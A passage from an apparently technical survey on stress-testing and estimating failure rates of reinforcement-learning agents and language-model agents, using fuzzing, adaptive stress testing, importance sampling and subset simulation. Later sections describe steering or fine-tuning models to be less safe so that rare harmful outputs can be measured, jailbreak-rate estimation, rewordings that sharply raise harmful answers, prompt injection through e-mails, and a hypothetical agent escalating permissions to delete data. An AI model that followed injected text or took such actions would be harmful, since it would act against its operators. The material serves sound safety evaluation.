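The quality of a metamorphic rule depends on how well the testers know the system. A rule that does not always hold will produce false alarms, and the agent will satisfy a rule that is too loose even when it behaves badly. Rules about outcomes are safer than rules about single actions, since an agent can often reach the same result in several ways.

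### The most likely path to failure

Fuzzing may find an unlikely failure, such as one that requires a heat wave, a broken valve and a record load in the same hour. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it to find the most likely near mid-air collisions for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system.

The method trains a second agent, the stress tester, which chooses the disturbances at each step, such as a gust of wind or a jump in load. Its task is to reach a failure by the most probable sequence of disturbances:

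maximise Pr(x₁ | s₁) · Pr(x₂ | s₂) · … · Pr(x_T | s_T), provided that the episode ends in failure

Here xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state in which it occurs. The method rewards the stress tester with log Pr(xₜ | sₜ) for each disturbance, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. It adds a bonus if the episode ends in failure. Otherwise it subtracts the miss distance, which measures how close the episode came to failure, so that the stress tester can learn from near misses.

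Suppose, with invented numbers, that two paths overheat the room. One needs three moderate surges in load, each with a probability of 0.1, so its log-probability is 3 × ln 0.1 = −6.9. The other needs one extreme surge with a probability of 0.0001, so its log-probability is ln 0.0001 = −9.2. The stress tester ranks the first path higher because it is ten times as likely. Testing only single extreme surges would miss that path.

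The result depends on the probabilities that the testers supply. If their model treats hot weather and high load as independent when they tend to coincide, the stress tester will underestimate how likely that combination is. The most likely path is also only one of the possible paths, so its probability is not the agent's overall failure rate.

A search can also produce unrealistic scenarios. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) stress-tested a ship's collision-avoidance system by controlling the ships around it. In earlier work, the stress tester had set another ship's acceleration at short, fixed intervals, and that ship often swerved abruptly or kept steering at its target in ways no real captain would. An improved version lets each ship choose a new waypoint only after reaching the last one, and every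 waypoint has to bring it closer to its destination. The method had found only near-collisions when it controlled one such ship, but with several it generated realistic scenarios that ended in collisions.

Lee also describes a differential version, which looks for failures that occur in one system but not another. The cooling operator could use it to find likely days on which the new agent overheats the room and the existing controller does not, or to compare the agent before and after a repair.

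### Tests that nobody could pass

If the servers give off more heat than all ten cooling units can remove, the room will overheat under any policy, so testers learn nothing about the agent from the failure. A search that optimises for failure will tend to move towards such tests. Testers therefore need evidence that a better policy would have passed.

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) run a second, more reliable policy from the same configuration and count a failure only if this policy succeeds. The check is cautious because it also discards tests that a still better policy could have passed.

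A second learned policy may fail in the same situations as the first. Agents with very different networks failed in Ruderman and colleagues' mazes, although a person could see the way out. If the testers had used one of those agents to check whether another's failures were avoidable, they would have thrown out some of their most important findings. A simple controller built on other principles is a safer check. For the cooled room, the operator can run every fan and valve at full power. This wastes electricity, but if even full cooling can't hold the temperature, no policy is likely to.

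In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues avoid most tests that no agent could pass. Before testing an agent that plays Super Mario Bros., their program searches for a sequence of actions that completes the level, backing up and trying something else whenever it reaches a fatal situation. The points where it had to back up mark the boundary between situations that a player can survive and those that are already lost. The testers then replay the successful run up to a point near a boundary and let the agent take over, knowing from the rest of the run that a way out exists.

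Chance complicates this search, because an action that was safe once may be fatal the next time. To see every possible result of an action with confidence c, the program has to repeat it

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

times, where p is the probability of the rarest result. For a result that occurs one time in ten and a confidence of 90%, that is 22 repetitions. For the same reason, Tappler and colleagues run each test of the agent several times and report how often it fails.

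### Six methods compared

Researchers have usually evaluated each new fuzzer on their own choice of tasks, often without comparing it with random testing. In July 2026 Kang and colleagues published a comparison of five fuzzers and random testing under the same conditions. Each method ran for 12 hours in each of three environments, and the team repeated every run five times.

The tests used three environments: MountainCar, where a weak car has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley; BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot walks on rough ground; and CARLA, a driving simulator. The team deliberately chose good agents, which failed in 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random configurations, respectively. The policies used to check validity failed in 0%, 0% and 2.5%.

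MDPFuzz was included in the updated version that followed the replication study. The fuzzers search for failures in different ways. CureFuzz favours situations that a small network finds hard to predict. G-Model produces unusual configurations with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. SeqDivFuzz stops runs that resemble earlier ones, and QDFuzz tries to collect failures for many kinds of behaviour.

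The table gives the average number of distinct valid crashes. The "±" figures are standard deviations across repeats, as a percentage of the average. The last column gives the number of groups the team found when it sorted the CARLA crashes by how the vehicle behaved.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA | Kinds of CARLA crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 ± 4.5% | 6.2 |
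| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 ± 55.1% | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 ± 41.6% | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 ± 9.4% | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 ± 66.9% | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 ± 68.2% | 4.2 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task, but random testing came second on the two simpler ones, largely because it was fast. On BipedalWalker, random testing ran about 445,000 episodes, and 1.8% of them were crashes. QDFuzz had a higher crash rate, 5.6%, but its calculations left time for only 132,000 episodes. SeqDivFuzz ran only 7,400. In CARLA, an episode takes about 18 seconds, so all the methods ran similar numbers of tests, and choosing tests well mattered more.

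The same fault can be counted more than once, because Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as distinct if they differ even slightly in either their starting configuration or the course of the run. MDPFuzz's 291 crashes in CARLA fell into two groups, the fewest of any method. G-Model found about a hundred fewer crashes, but they fell into five times as many groups. An operator would learn more about what can go wrong from G-Model's list.

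The spread between repeats also makes MDPFuzz's lead in CARLA less certain. A standard deviation of 55% is about 160 crashes, so a single 12-hour run could easily have found fewer crashes than random testing. The average of five runs has a standard error of about 72 crashes, more than half of the 134-crash lead over random testing. MDPFuzz's lead is much more certain on BipedalWalker, where its results varied by only 9%.

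The methods rarely found crashes from the same seeds. Gross and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tested a Lunar Lander agent. An evolutionary search and a fuzzer each found particular clusters of failures, while random testing showed that the agent was especially unsafe when something pushed it down and to the right. If one method finds no failures, that is therefore weak evidence that the others would find none.

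### Retraining on the crashes

Crashes can serve as training data for the agent. Kang and colleagues tried this only on BipedalWalker, because training on CARLA would have taken more than a month. They mixed 10,000 steps from crashes with 90,000 steps of normal operation and had the agent learn from the crash steps ten times as often. Then they ran the same fuzzer for another 12 hours and tested each retrained agent on 1,000 random configurations. The original agent had failed on 1.6% of these configurations.

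| Source of the crashes | Crashes before | Crashes after | Failures in random tests | Of which new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 4,399 | 4,044 | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| MDPFuzz | 8,952 | 7,203 | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| CureFuzz | 804 | 804 | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| G-Model | 773 | 664 | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 85 | 75 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| QDFuzz | 2,418 | 1,414 | 1.9% | 1.5% |

QDFuzz's agent improved most when tested with the fuzzer that had supplied the crashes for retraining, with 41.5% fewer crashes. But it got worse in the random tests. The original agent failed in 16 of the 1,000 configurations, while the retrained one failed in 19, including 15 that the original had passed. Retraining therefore fixed 12 failures and introduced 15. Every other retrained version also had new failures, including the two whose overall failure rate fell.

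Retraining an agent on the crashes found by one fuzzer sometimes made it weaker against other testing methods. Random testing found 48% more crashes after the agent was retrained on CureFuzz's crashes, and MDPFuzz found 31% more after retraining on QDFuzz's. Only SeqDivFuzz's crashes made the agent more robust against all six methods, by between 2% and 80%, even though they were the fewest. Kang and colleagues attribute this to variety, since SeqDivFuzz discards runs that resemble each other. Pang and colleagues had earlier reported that repairs based on MDPFuzz's findings eliminated 79% of crashes. The newer results suggest that testers should not rely on such a figure until they have also tested the repaired agent with other search methods and new random tests.

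Kang and colleagues also used the crashes to build a warning system. They trained a classifier to tell the last 25 steps before a crash from 25 steps of a successful run, and it was right in 93% to 100% of cases, even for crashes found by other fuzzers. But a robot 25 steps from hitting the ground may already be falling, so the result does not show that a warning would come early enough to help.

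### Starting where the task is hardest

Lin and colleagues point out that testers usually know what makes a task hard, such as a pole that starts at a steep angle or a lander that is moving fast. Their method, prior random testing (PRT), starts with such cases and then spreads further tests as evenly as possible over the remaining configurations. It uses neither returns nor a learned model.

If a configuration is a single number between 0 and 1, and the tests so far have used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, PRT tests 1 next because it is 0.3 away from the nearest earlier test. It then tests 0.5, the midpoint of the widest gap, which is 0.2 away from its nearest neighbours. The method tends to test extreme values first. If the hardest cases lie in the middle of a range, as in Mountain Car, the tester supplies a formula that swaps the middle and the ends. For configurations with many numbers, PRT fills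 in one number at a time, starting with the one that has the largest gap, and each time uses only the earlier tests that resemble the new one so far.

The researchers tested agents that failed in only 56 to 226 of 100,000 random configurations. They measured the average number of tests each method needed to find a first failure, over 20 repeats.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
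|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD (the method behind QDFuzz) | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |

PRT needed between 58% and 87% fewer tests than random testing. On Cart Pole, where returns don't help locate failures, MDPFuzz did far worse than random testing. On Mountain Car, MDPFuzz beat PRT because low returns surrounded the failures and the testers had guessed slightly wrong about where the failures would be. The failures occurred when the car started a little up the slope, whereas the testers had expected them when it started at rest at the bottom of the valley. On the humanoid, PRT's advantage over CureFuzz and QD was not statistically significant.

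MDPFuzz looks much weaker here than in Kang and colleagues' benchmark, partly because that benchmark counts the total number of failures found, while this study measures the time to the first one. Once MDPFuzz has found one crash, it can produce many similar ones, which raises its total but doesn't help it find the first crash sooner. Finding that first failure is the difficult part when an agent almost never fails.

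Lin and colleagues also mapped where agents fail, using eight training algorithms on three tasks. They found solid blocks of failures where the task is hardest and isolated failures elsewhere. Because an agent can pass the hardest test and fail an easier one, testers who check only the extremes will miss some failures.

### A test plan for the cooling agent

This plan and its numbers are invented. A configuration consists of nine numbers: the day's highest outdoor temperature, the temperature of the incoming water, the room's starting temperature, the hour, size and length of a surge in load, and which cooling unit's valve sticks, when and for how long. Each number stays within a range the operator took from the logs. Simulating one day takes 20 seconds, so one processor can simulate 2,160 days in 12 hours.

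1. Set the oracle. A day fails if it meets the 32 °C rule or the safety system takes over, judged by the simulator's true temperatures. For each day that passes, the testers record the margin: 32 °C minus the highest temperature that any thermometer reached or exceeded for three readings in a row.
2. Set aside 1,000 random days for use after repairs. No search may start from them.
3. Run 2,000 other random days as a baseline.
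4. Run 500 days with PRT, starting with hot weather, warm water, a large surge and a long valve fault.
5. Run a fuzzer five times, for 2,000 days each. It keeps configurations that shrink the margin, not those that lower the return.
6. Run adaptive stress testing for 2,000 days, with probabilities for weather, load and valve faults from three years of logs.
7. Take 500 days that the agent passed and rerun them with 10% less server heat. The agent should pass again without using noticeably more electricity.
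8. Rerun every failed day with all fans and valves at full power. If the room still overheats, the day does not count against the agent.
9. Sort the remaining failures by how the temperatures developed, and have an engineer look at a few from each group.

Steps 3 to 6, with the checks in steps 8 and 9, might produce these results.

| Search | Days simulated | Failed days | Full cooling also fails | Valid failures | Kinds of failure |
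|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,000 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| PRT | 500 | 21 | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| Fuzzing, five runs | 10,000 | 260 | 40 | 220 | 3 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 2,000 | 35 | 0 | 35 | 1 |

The fuzzer's 220 failures are variants of three problems, so they deserve less attention than their number suggests. The stress tester found only one kind of failure, which starts with two moderate surges an hour apart on a warm evening. The agent slows the fans too soon after the first surge, and the second arrives while the room is still warm. The operator repairs this fault first because it occurs under common conditions, without a broken valve or record temperature. The building's engineers handle the 53 days on which full cooling also failed, since a different policy would not help.

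After retraining, the testers run both the old and the new agent on the 1,000 days they set aside, then repeat all the searches with new random draws. They list the days the repair fixed separately from those it broke. The old agent might fail on two days and the new one on only one. If the old agent passes on the day the new one fails, the repair has introduced a new fault, and the testers need to find its cause before they accept the new version.

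## Estimating how often the agent will fail

In the invented test plan for the cooled room, fuzzing produced 220 valid failures in 10,000 simulated days (2.2%), and random testing produced 3 in 2,000 (0.15%). The fuzzing rate does not indicate how often the room will overheat in service, because a fuzzer deliberately picks bad days. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure is a different task from estimating its probability. The operator needs the probability to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

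### Plain sampling

In plain Monte Carlo sampling, testers draw each situation as often as it occurs in service, run the agent in it, and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. For the cooled room, they have to draw weather and load at their real frequencies, not evenly from their ranges.

Often the agent passes every run. If it fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result satisfies

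(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.3%. A language-model agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day could still fail 30 times a day. The cooled room has only one episode a day, so for it the same result allows about one failure a year.

One failure in n runs raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and three failures raise it to 7.8/n. These bounds require independent runs, so a hundred variants of the same hot day do not count as a hundred runs. The bounds are also invalid for runs that guided a repair, since the developers chose the new version partly because it passed them.

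Measuring a failure rate takes many more runs than bounding it. For n runs with a failure probability of p per run, the relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(np). Getting that error down to 10% takes about 100 failures, which means a million runs if the agent fails once in 10,000. If each run simulates one day and takes 20 seconds, a million runs would take 231 days on one processor.

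Real-world testing is slower still. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company for which one crash caused by its self-driving car outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the 3/n rule, its cars would have to drive 300 million miles without such a crash before the company could be 95% confident that the benefits outweigh the harm from crashes.

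### Importance sampling

Testers can save runs by drawing situations from a harsher distribution, in which failures are common, and then correcting for having done so. This is importance sampling. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in service and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · cᵢ, with w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where cᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it passed. The weight w(x) is small for situations that the test includes more often than they occur in service.

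Suppose, with invented numbers, that a very large surge in load occurs on 1 day in 4,000. The testers simulate 1,000 days and put such a surge into half of them. Each surge day has a weight of (1/4,000) / (1/2) = 0.0005. The agent fails on 200 of these days and on none of the others, so the estimate is

p̂ = 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. The relative standard error is about 6%. Plain sampling would need 2.5 million runs for the same precision, and 1,000 plain runs would probably contain no failure at all.

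If the harsher distribution gives every possible failure some chance of appearing, the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true rate. A single test can still be badly wrong. Suppose that the agent also fails on 1 ordinary day in 2,000, through a fault unrelated to surges, which makes the true rate 6 in 10,000. The 500 ordinary days in the test have a 78% chance of containing no such failure, and the testers then report 1 in 10,000, a sixth of the true rate. If one does appear, it has a weight of 2 instead of 0.0005, and the estimate rises to 21 in 10,000.

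In the usual result, the testers see 200 failures, all with the same weight, and calculate a small standard error, so nothing alerts them to the problem. If they had put a surge into every simulated day, the estimate would have left out the second fault however many days they ran.

### Learning from weaker agents

The testers therefore need a distribution that favours failures of every kind. Uesato and colleagues built one with a failure predictor. Their finished agent, a simulated humanoid, fell in only about one episode in 110,000, and its whole training had taken about 300,000 episodes. Because earlier versions had fallen much more often, they trained the predictor on records from the agent's training, with the stage of training and the amount of random exploration as additional inputs. Indago's developers later trained their predictor on training records too.

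To estimate the failure rate, testers draw a situation x from the ordinary distribution and accept it with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted probability of failure. They run the agent only in accepted situations, so rejected ones take almost no compute.

The square root keeps easy situations in the test. Suppose the predictor gives 99% of situations a failure probability of 0.0001 and the other 1% a probability of 0.04. With the square root, the hard situations make up 17% of the runs. If the testers accepted situations with probability f(x) instead, the hard situations would make up 80% of the runs. A failure in an easy situation would then have a weight of about 5, compared with 1.2 under the square root. Uesato and colleagues prove that the square root gives the lowest variance when the predictor is exact and chance partly determines the outcome of each run.

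The predictor has to get the ranking of situations by risk roughly right, which requires the finished agent to fail in ways related to its predecessors' failures. It can be wrong about the overall level of risk. If all its outputs are ten times too high, the test still samples situations in the same proportions, and the error cancels out of the weights. This matters because a predictor trained on weak agents tends to overestimate risk.

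The researchers counted how many episodes each method needed for its estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of repetitions. The predictor reduced this number from 11,000 to 750 in a driving simulator, a factor of about 14, and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid, a factor of 34. It reduced the episodes needed to find a single failure by more, with median factors of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. The reductions are smaller for estimation because a search can stop at the easiest failure to find, whereas an estimate has to include all failures.

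The method also helped the testers choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training, 36 never failed in plain testing, so the testers had no basis for choosing among them. Using the predictor-guided estimates, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one plain sampling would have selected. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version was not the safest.

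If the predictor misses a kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low, as with the ordinary-day fault. Uesato and colleagues propose also running plain sampling, which at most doubles the amount of testing, and using the plain-sampling estimate if it finds several failures. For the humanoid, they also used a predictor that gives higher failure probabilities to situations unlike any in its training data.

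### Correcting a predictor during the test

Testers who receive a finished agent from a supplier may have no training records. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) train the predictor on a surrogate, a different agent that does the same job, and correct the predictor as results from the real agent come in. Their method, IRTest, draws a share ε of situations from the ordinary distribution and the rest from those that the predictor flags as dangerous, so no weight can exceed 1/ε. With ε = 0.2, a failure that the predictor missed has a weight of at most 5, which limits how much it can distort the estimate.

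The ordinary draws also keep the predictor from learning only about failures it already predicts. The researchers tested a two-legged walker 150,000 times and updated the predictor after every 5,000 tests. The final predictor flagged 27% of the failures in a separate test set when trained with ε = 0.2, compared with 4.5% when trained with no ordinary draws.

In all three simulated tasks, the corrections improved average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the predictor separates failures from successes. It rose from 0.12 to 0.59 on a task where several agents must reach landmarks without colliding, but only from 0.18 to 0.27 on the walker.

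When tests are expensive, IRTest adjusts only how it mixes three existing predictors. After 10,000 tests on the landmark task, the mixture scored 0.54, compared with 0.21 for the version that retrains a whole network. However, one of the three predictors had learned from the agent under test, so the method mainly had to identify that predictor. A tester whose three surrogates all differ from the real agent should expect a lower score. Yang, Xu and colleagues measured how well IRTest predicts and finds failures, but not how accurately it estimates an overall failure rate.

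### Subset simulation

If the testers can measure how close a successful run came to failure, they can approach the failure in stages. Subset simulation writes a small probability as a product of larger ones:

P(F) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F_L | F_(L−1))

F₁ is a mild event, each later event is a more severe subset of the one before it, and the last is the failure itself. For the cooled room, the measure of severity can be the highest temperature held for three readings that day, as in the failure rule. All numbers here are invented.

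1. Simulate 1,000 days drawn as they occur in service. The hottest 10% have peaks above 28.5 °C, which becomes the first threshold.
2. Starting from those 100 days, make small random changes to weather, load and faults. Reject any change that brings the peak back below the threshold, and accept the others at rates that keep the days in the proportions in which they occur in service. Continue until there are 1,000 days above 28.5 °C.
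3. The hottest 10% of these have peaks above 30.0 °C. Repeat from there, which gives a third threshold of 31.2 °C.
4. Among 1,000 days above 31.2 °C, 200 also exceed 32 °C. The estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 1 day in 5,000.

This takes about 4,000 simulated days. If all the days were independent, the relative error would be about 18%, and plain sampling would need about 160,000 days to match it. The real error is larger because each new day resembles the one it came from. Subset simulation's advantage grows as failures become rarer, because a failure ten times as rare requires only one more stage. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probability of 1 in 100,000 requires about 100,000 samples with subset simulation and ten million with plain sampling.

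Subset simulation depends on how closeness to failure is measured. Uesato and colleagues ruled it out for their agents because they recorded only whether a run failed, so they had no way to define intermediate stages. The method can also miss a failure that has no near misses. If a particular combination of valve faults raises the temperature from 26 to 35 °C, while similar combinations leave it at 26 °C, the first stage will probably discard every day that could have led to that failure.

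### Rare outputs of a language model

A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of one) at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so it can answer the same request safely a thousand times and then give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it instead picked tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

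To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers made the model less safe by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. They sampled from the altered model and used importance sampling to weight the answers. This matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights and examples of harmful answers. It also relies on a second model, which can be wrong, to judge which answers are harmful.

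Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went down to probabilities of one in a billion. They train a modified copy of the model to produce the event more often. A score that can be calculated for every answer, even one in which the event does not occur, pushes the copy towards the event. A penalty limits how far its choices depart from the original's, and the method strengthens the penalty when the weights become too uneven. The researchers then freeze the copy, draw new answers from it and weight each answer y by

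w(y) = Π p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / q(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the original model, q the copy and yₜ the token at position t. Small differences multiply quickly. If the original is 10% more likely than the copy to choose each of 50 tokens, the weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

The score doesn't have to match the failure exactly. If an agent might gain extra permissions and delete important data, the score could give a high value to every attempt to issue the delete command. This would waste samples on attempts without the permissions, but a score that ignored one route to the deletion could make the estimate far too low. The sample can't show that every route is covered, because the missing answers are the ones that would have had very large weights.

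The tests covered 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. The events were kept simple, such as a particular word appearing within the next 50 tokens, so that accurate reference values could be calculated. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 128 samples from the trained copy gave a typical error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, with 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true value. These estimates are too coarse to compare two similar agents, but they can distinguish a risk of one in a hundred million from one in ten thousand.

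Training the copy takes a lot of compute, so the method saves compute overall only for very rare events. The table shows what it took for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value when three given words had to appear in order. A compute saving below 1 means plain sampling used less compute overall.

| Probability of the event | Samples, plain | Samples, unalignment | Compute saving including training |
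|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
| 3.0 in 100,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| 5.8 in a million | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| 1.3 in a million | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

The values in the plain-sampling column are close to 3 divided by the event's probability. An estimate of zero can never be within a factor of ten of the true probability, so testers need enough samples for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once, as in the 3/n rule. For single words with probabilities between one in a hundred million and one in ten million, the average compute saving on GPT-2 was more than 800-fold.

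Yang, Mittal and colleagues measured errors in orders of magnitude because the usual measure, squared relative error, penalizes underestimates too lightly. It gives an estimate of zero an error of only 1, but an estimate ten times too high an error of 81. A method that misses most failures can therefore score better than one that occasionally overestimates how often they occur.

A third approach needs neither an altered model nor extra training. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses the model partway through its answers, copies the partial answers that look likely to lead to failure and drops some of the others. Suppose that 5 of 100 partial answers look dangerous and each of the 100 has a weight of 0.01. The method might continue with 50 dangerous and 50 harmless ones, splitting the dangerous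 answers' total weight of 0.05 equally so that each has a weight of 0.001. If ten of the dangerous ones and none of the harmless ones end in failure, the estimate is 0.01. Misjudging which partial answers are dangerous makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

### What SCARCE's 2.6% error means

SCARCE adapts subset simulation to jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules. Since there is no direct measure of how close an answer is to a violation, Wang, Dong and colleagues score each answer along the direction in which a judge model's internal activations vary most. The simulation's stages lead to a region of high scores that only partly overlaps with real jailbreaks, so the researchers multiply the estimated probability of that region by precision divided by recall. Precision is the share of answers in the region that are jailbreaks, and recall is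 the share of jailbreaks that fall in the region. They estimate both from labelled examples.

The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. But the reference values had an average uncertainty of 27.9% in either direction, so the result shows only that the two agree within a wide margin. When the team used the old correction on another style of attack, the error was about 42%. Recalculating the correction from labelled examples of the new attack reduced the error to 2.9%, but a tester would not have such examples for an unseen attack.

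The jailbreaks were also less rare than the final figures suggest. The automated attacker succeeded in 5 to 25% of cases, and the researchers multiplied this rate by an assumed share of hostile users. A share of 1 in 1,000 gives 0.5 to 2.5 jailbreaks per 10,000 uses. If the true share is 1 in 100, the rate is ten times as high.

SCARCE comes with a mathematical guarantee that, under the method's assumptions and at 95% confidence, its estimate is no more than 20 times too high. An operator deciding on release would be more worried about an estimate that is too low, but the guarantee does not limit how low it can be.

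### The distribution in service

All these methods assume that the testers know how often each situation will occur in service. In importance sampling these frequencies are p(x), in subset simulation they determine which random changes the testers accept, and in SCARCE they include the share of hostile users. Yang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that testers cannot observe this distribution of situations directly, and approximate it with data from the surrogate agents.

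A language model's probability of giving a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobia, one rephrasing raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. If 1% of the people who make this request use that rephrasing, the overall probability is at least 0.28%, more than 20,000 times the figure for the original wording.

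A set of test requests can predict the risk from new ones if both come from the same distribution. Let F(τ) be the share of requests whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 99.9% of requests are below a given level of risk, a thousand new ones have a 63% chance of including at least one above it. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their rephrased requests and predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. But they split a single collection at random, so the experiment did not test what happens when users' requests differ from the testers'.

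The cooling operator has the same difficulty with surges. The estimate of 1 failure in 10,000 days assumed that a very large surge occurs on 1 day in 4,000, but three years of logs cover only 1,095 days. If the logs show no such surge, then by the 3/n rule the frequency could still be up to 1 day in 365. The agent failed on 40% of days with these surges, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 11 in 10,000 days. The 6% sampling error is small compared with this elevenfold difference. The operator can recalculate the weights for each plausible surge frequency without simulating more days, and report the resulting range of failure rates alongside the 40% failure rate on surge days, which does not depend on how often surges occur.

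## Testing agents built on language models

Suppose the operator of the invented data centre also wants a maintenance assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads service tickets and suppliers' e-mails instead of a fixed list of numbers. It can look up temperature records, book technicians, order parts and change a room's temperature limit. An episode is one ticket, from its arrival to the assistant's closing report.

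Testers can use both shift tests and attacks on agents built on language models, with some changes. They can increase a thermometer error step by step because it is measured in degrees, but a reworded ticket has no comparable measure, so they have to check instead that the new wording still means the same thing.

A language-model agent's behavior also varies between runs when nothing has changed, and testers usually can't remove that variation with a shared seed, as they can in a simulator. A setting called the temperature controls how randomly the model picks its words, and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that outputs vary even at zero because rounding errors depend on how the hardware schedules its calculations, which changes with the load from other users. A tester who runs a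 task once before a change and once after it can therefore mistake random variation for an effect of the change.

The biggest difference for security is that an attacker can give the agent instructions. A language model takes in its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in a supplier's e-mail as an instruction. An attacker who falsifies thermometer readings can mislead the cooling agent about the room but can't instruct it.

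### Changing the words and the tools

Rabanser and colleagues test for natural variation and accidental faults, not for attacks. The examples in the table are invented.

| Change | What stays the same | For the maintenance assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded request | The task | "Book a technician for unit 4" becomes "Unit 4 needs a technician, please arrange a visit" |
| Reordered fields | The data | A temperature record lists the time before the unit number instead of after it |
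| Altered tool interface | What the tool does | The booking tool calls a parameter "room_id" instead of "room", or expects dates in another format |
| Injected tool fault | The task and the tool's purpose | The booking service times out, rejects the login or returns a garbled reply |

The researchers had another model write five rewordings of each task. They also changed names and formats in the tools at a medium intensity and injected faults with a probability of 0.2. If each tool call fails with that probability, a task with ten calls has an 89% chance of at least one fault, so an agent that gives up at the first error will complete few such tasks.

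The oracle, which decides whether the agent passed, needs to be designed as carefully as the fault. If the booking service times out after recording a visit, an assistant that simply tries again will book two technicians. A check that only verifies that a technician is booked would count this as a success.

The score for each kind of change is a ratio of accuracies, where accuracy is the share of tasks completed correctly:

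R = min(accuracy under the change / baseline accuracy, 1)

If the assistant completes 80 of 100 tickets normally and 60 with injected faults, the ratio R is 0.75. An assistant that completes 40 tickets in both conditions has an R of 1, even though it completes fewer tickets under faults than the first. R is therefore only useful alongside the baseline. It can also hide failures, because it stays at 1 when a change breaks ten tickets and happens to fix ten others.

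The cap at 1 introduces a small bias. Even if a change has no effect, chance puts some measured ratios above 1 and others below it. The cap lowers only the high ones, so the average comes out slightly under 1. With few tasks, chance causes much more error than the cap. On 50 tickets with accuracy near 80%, the difference between two single passes can have a standard error of about eight percentage points, which could hide a real loss of four points.

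### Consistency across repeated runs

To measure how far an agent's results vary, testers run each task several times and calculate the share p of runs that succeed. Rabanser and colleagues score the task as

C = (2p − 1)²

and average C over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs has p = 0.8 and scores 0.6² = 0.36. Five successes in ten runs score 0. Ten successes score 1, and so do ten failures, because the measure concerns repeatability and not skill.

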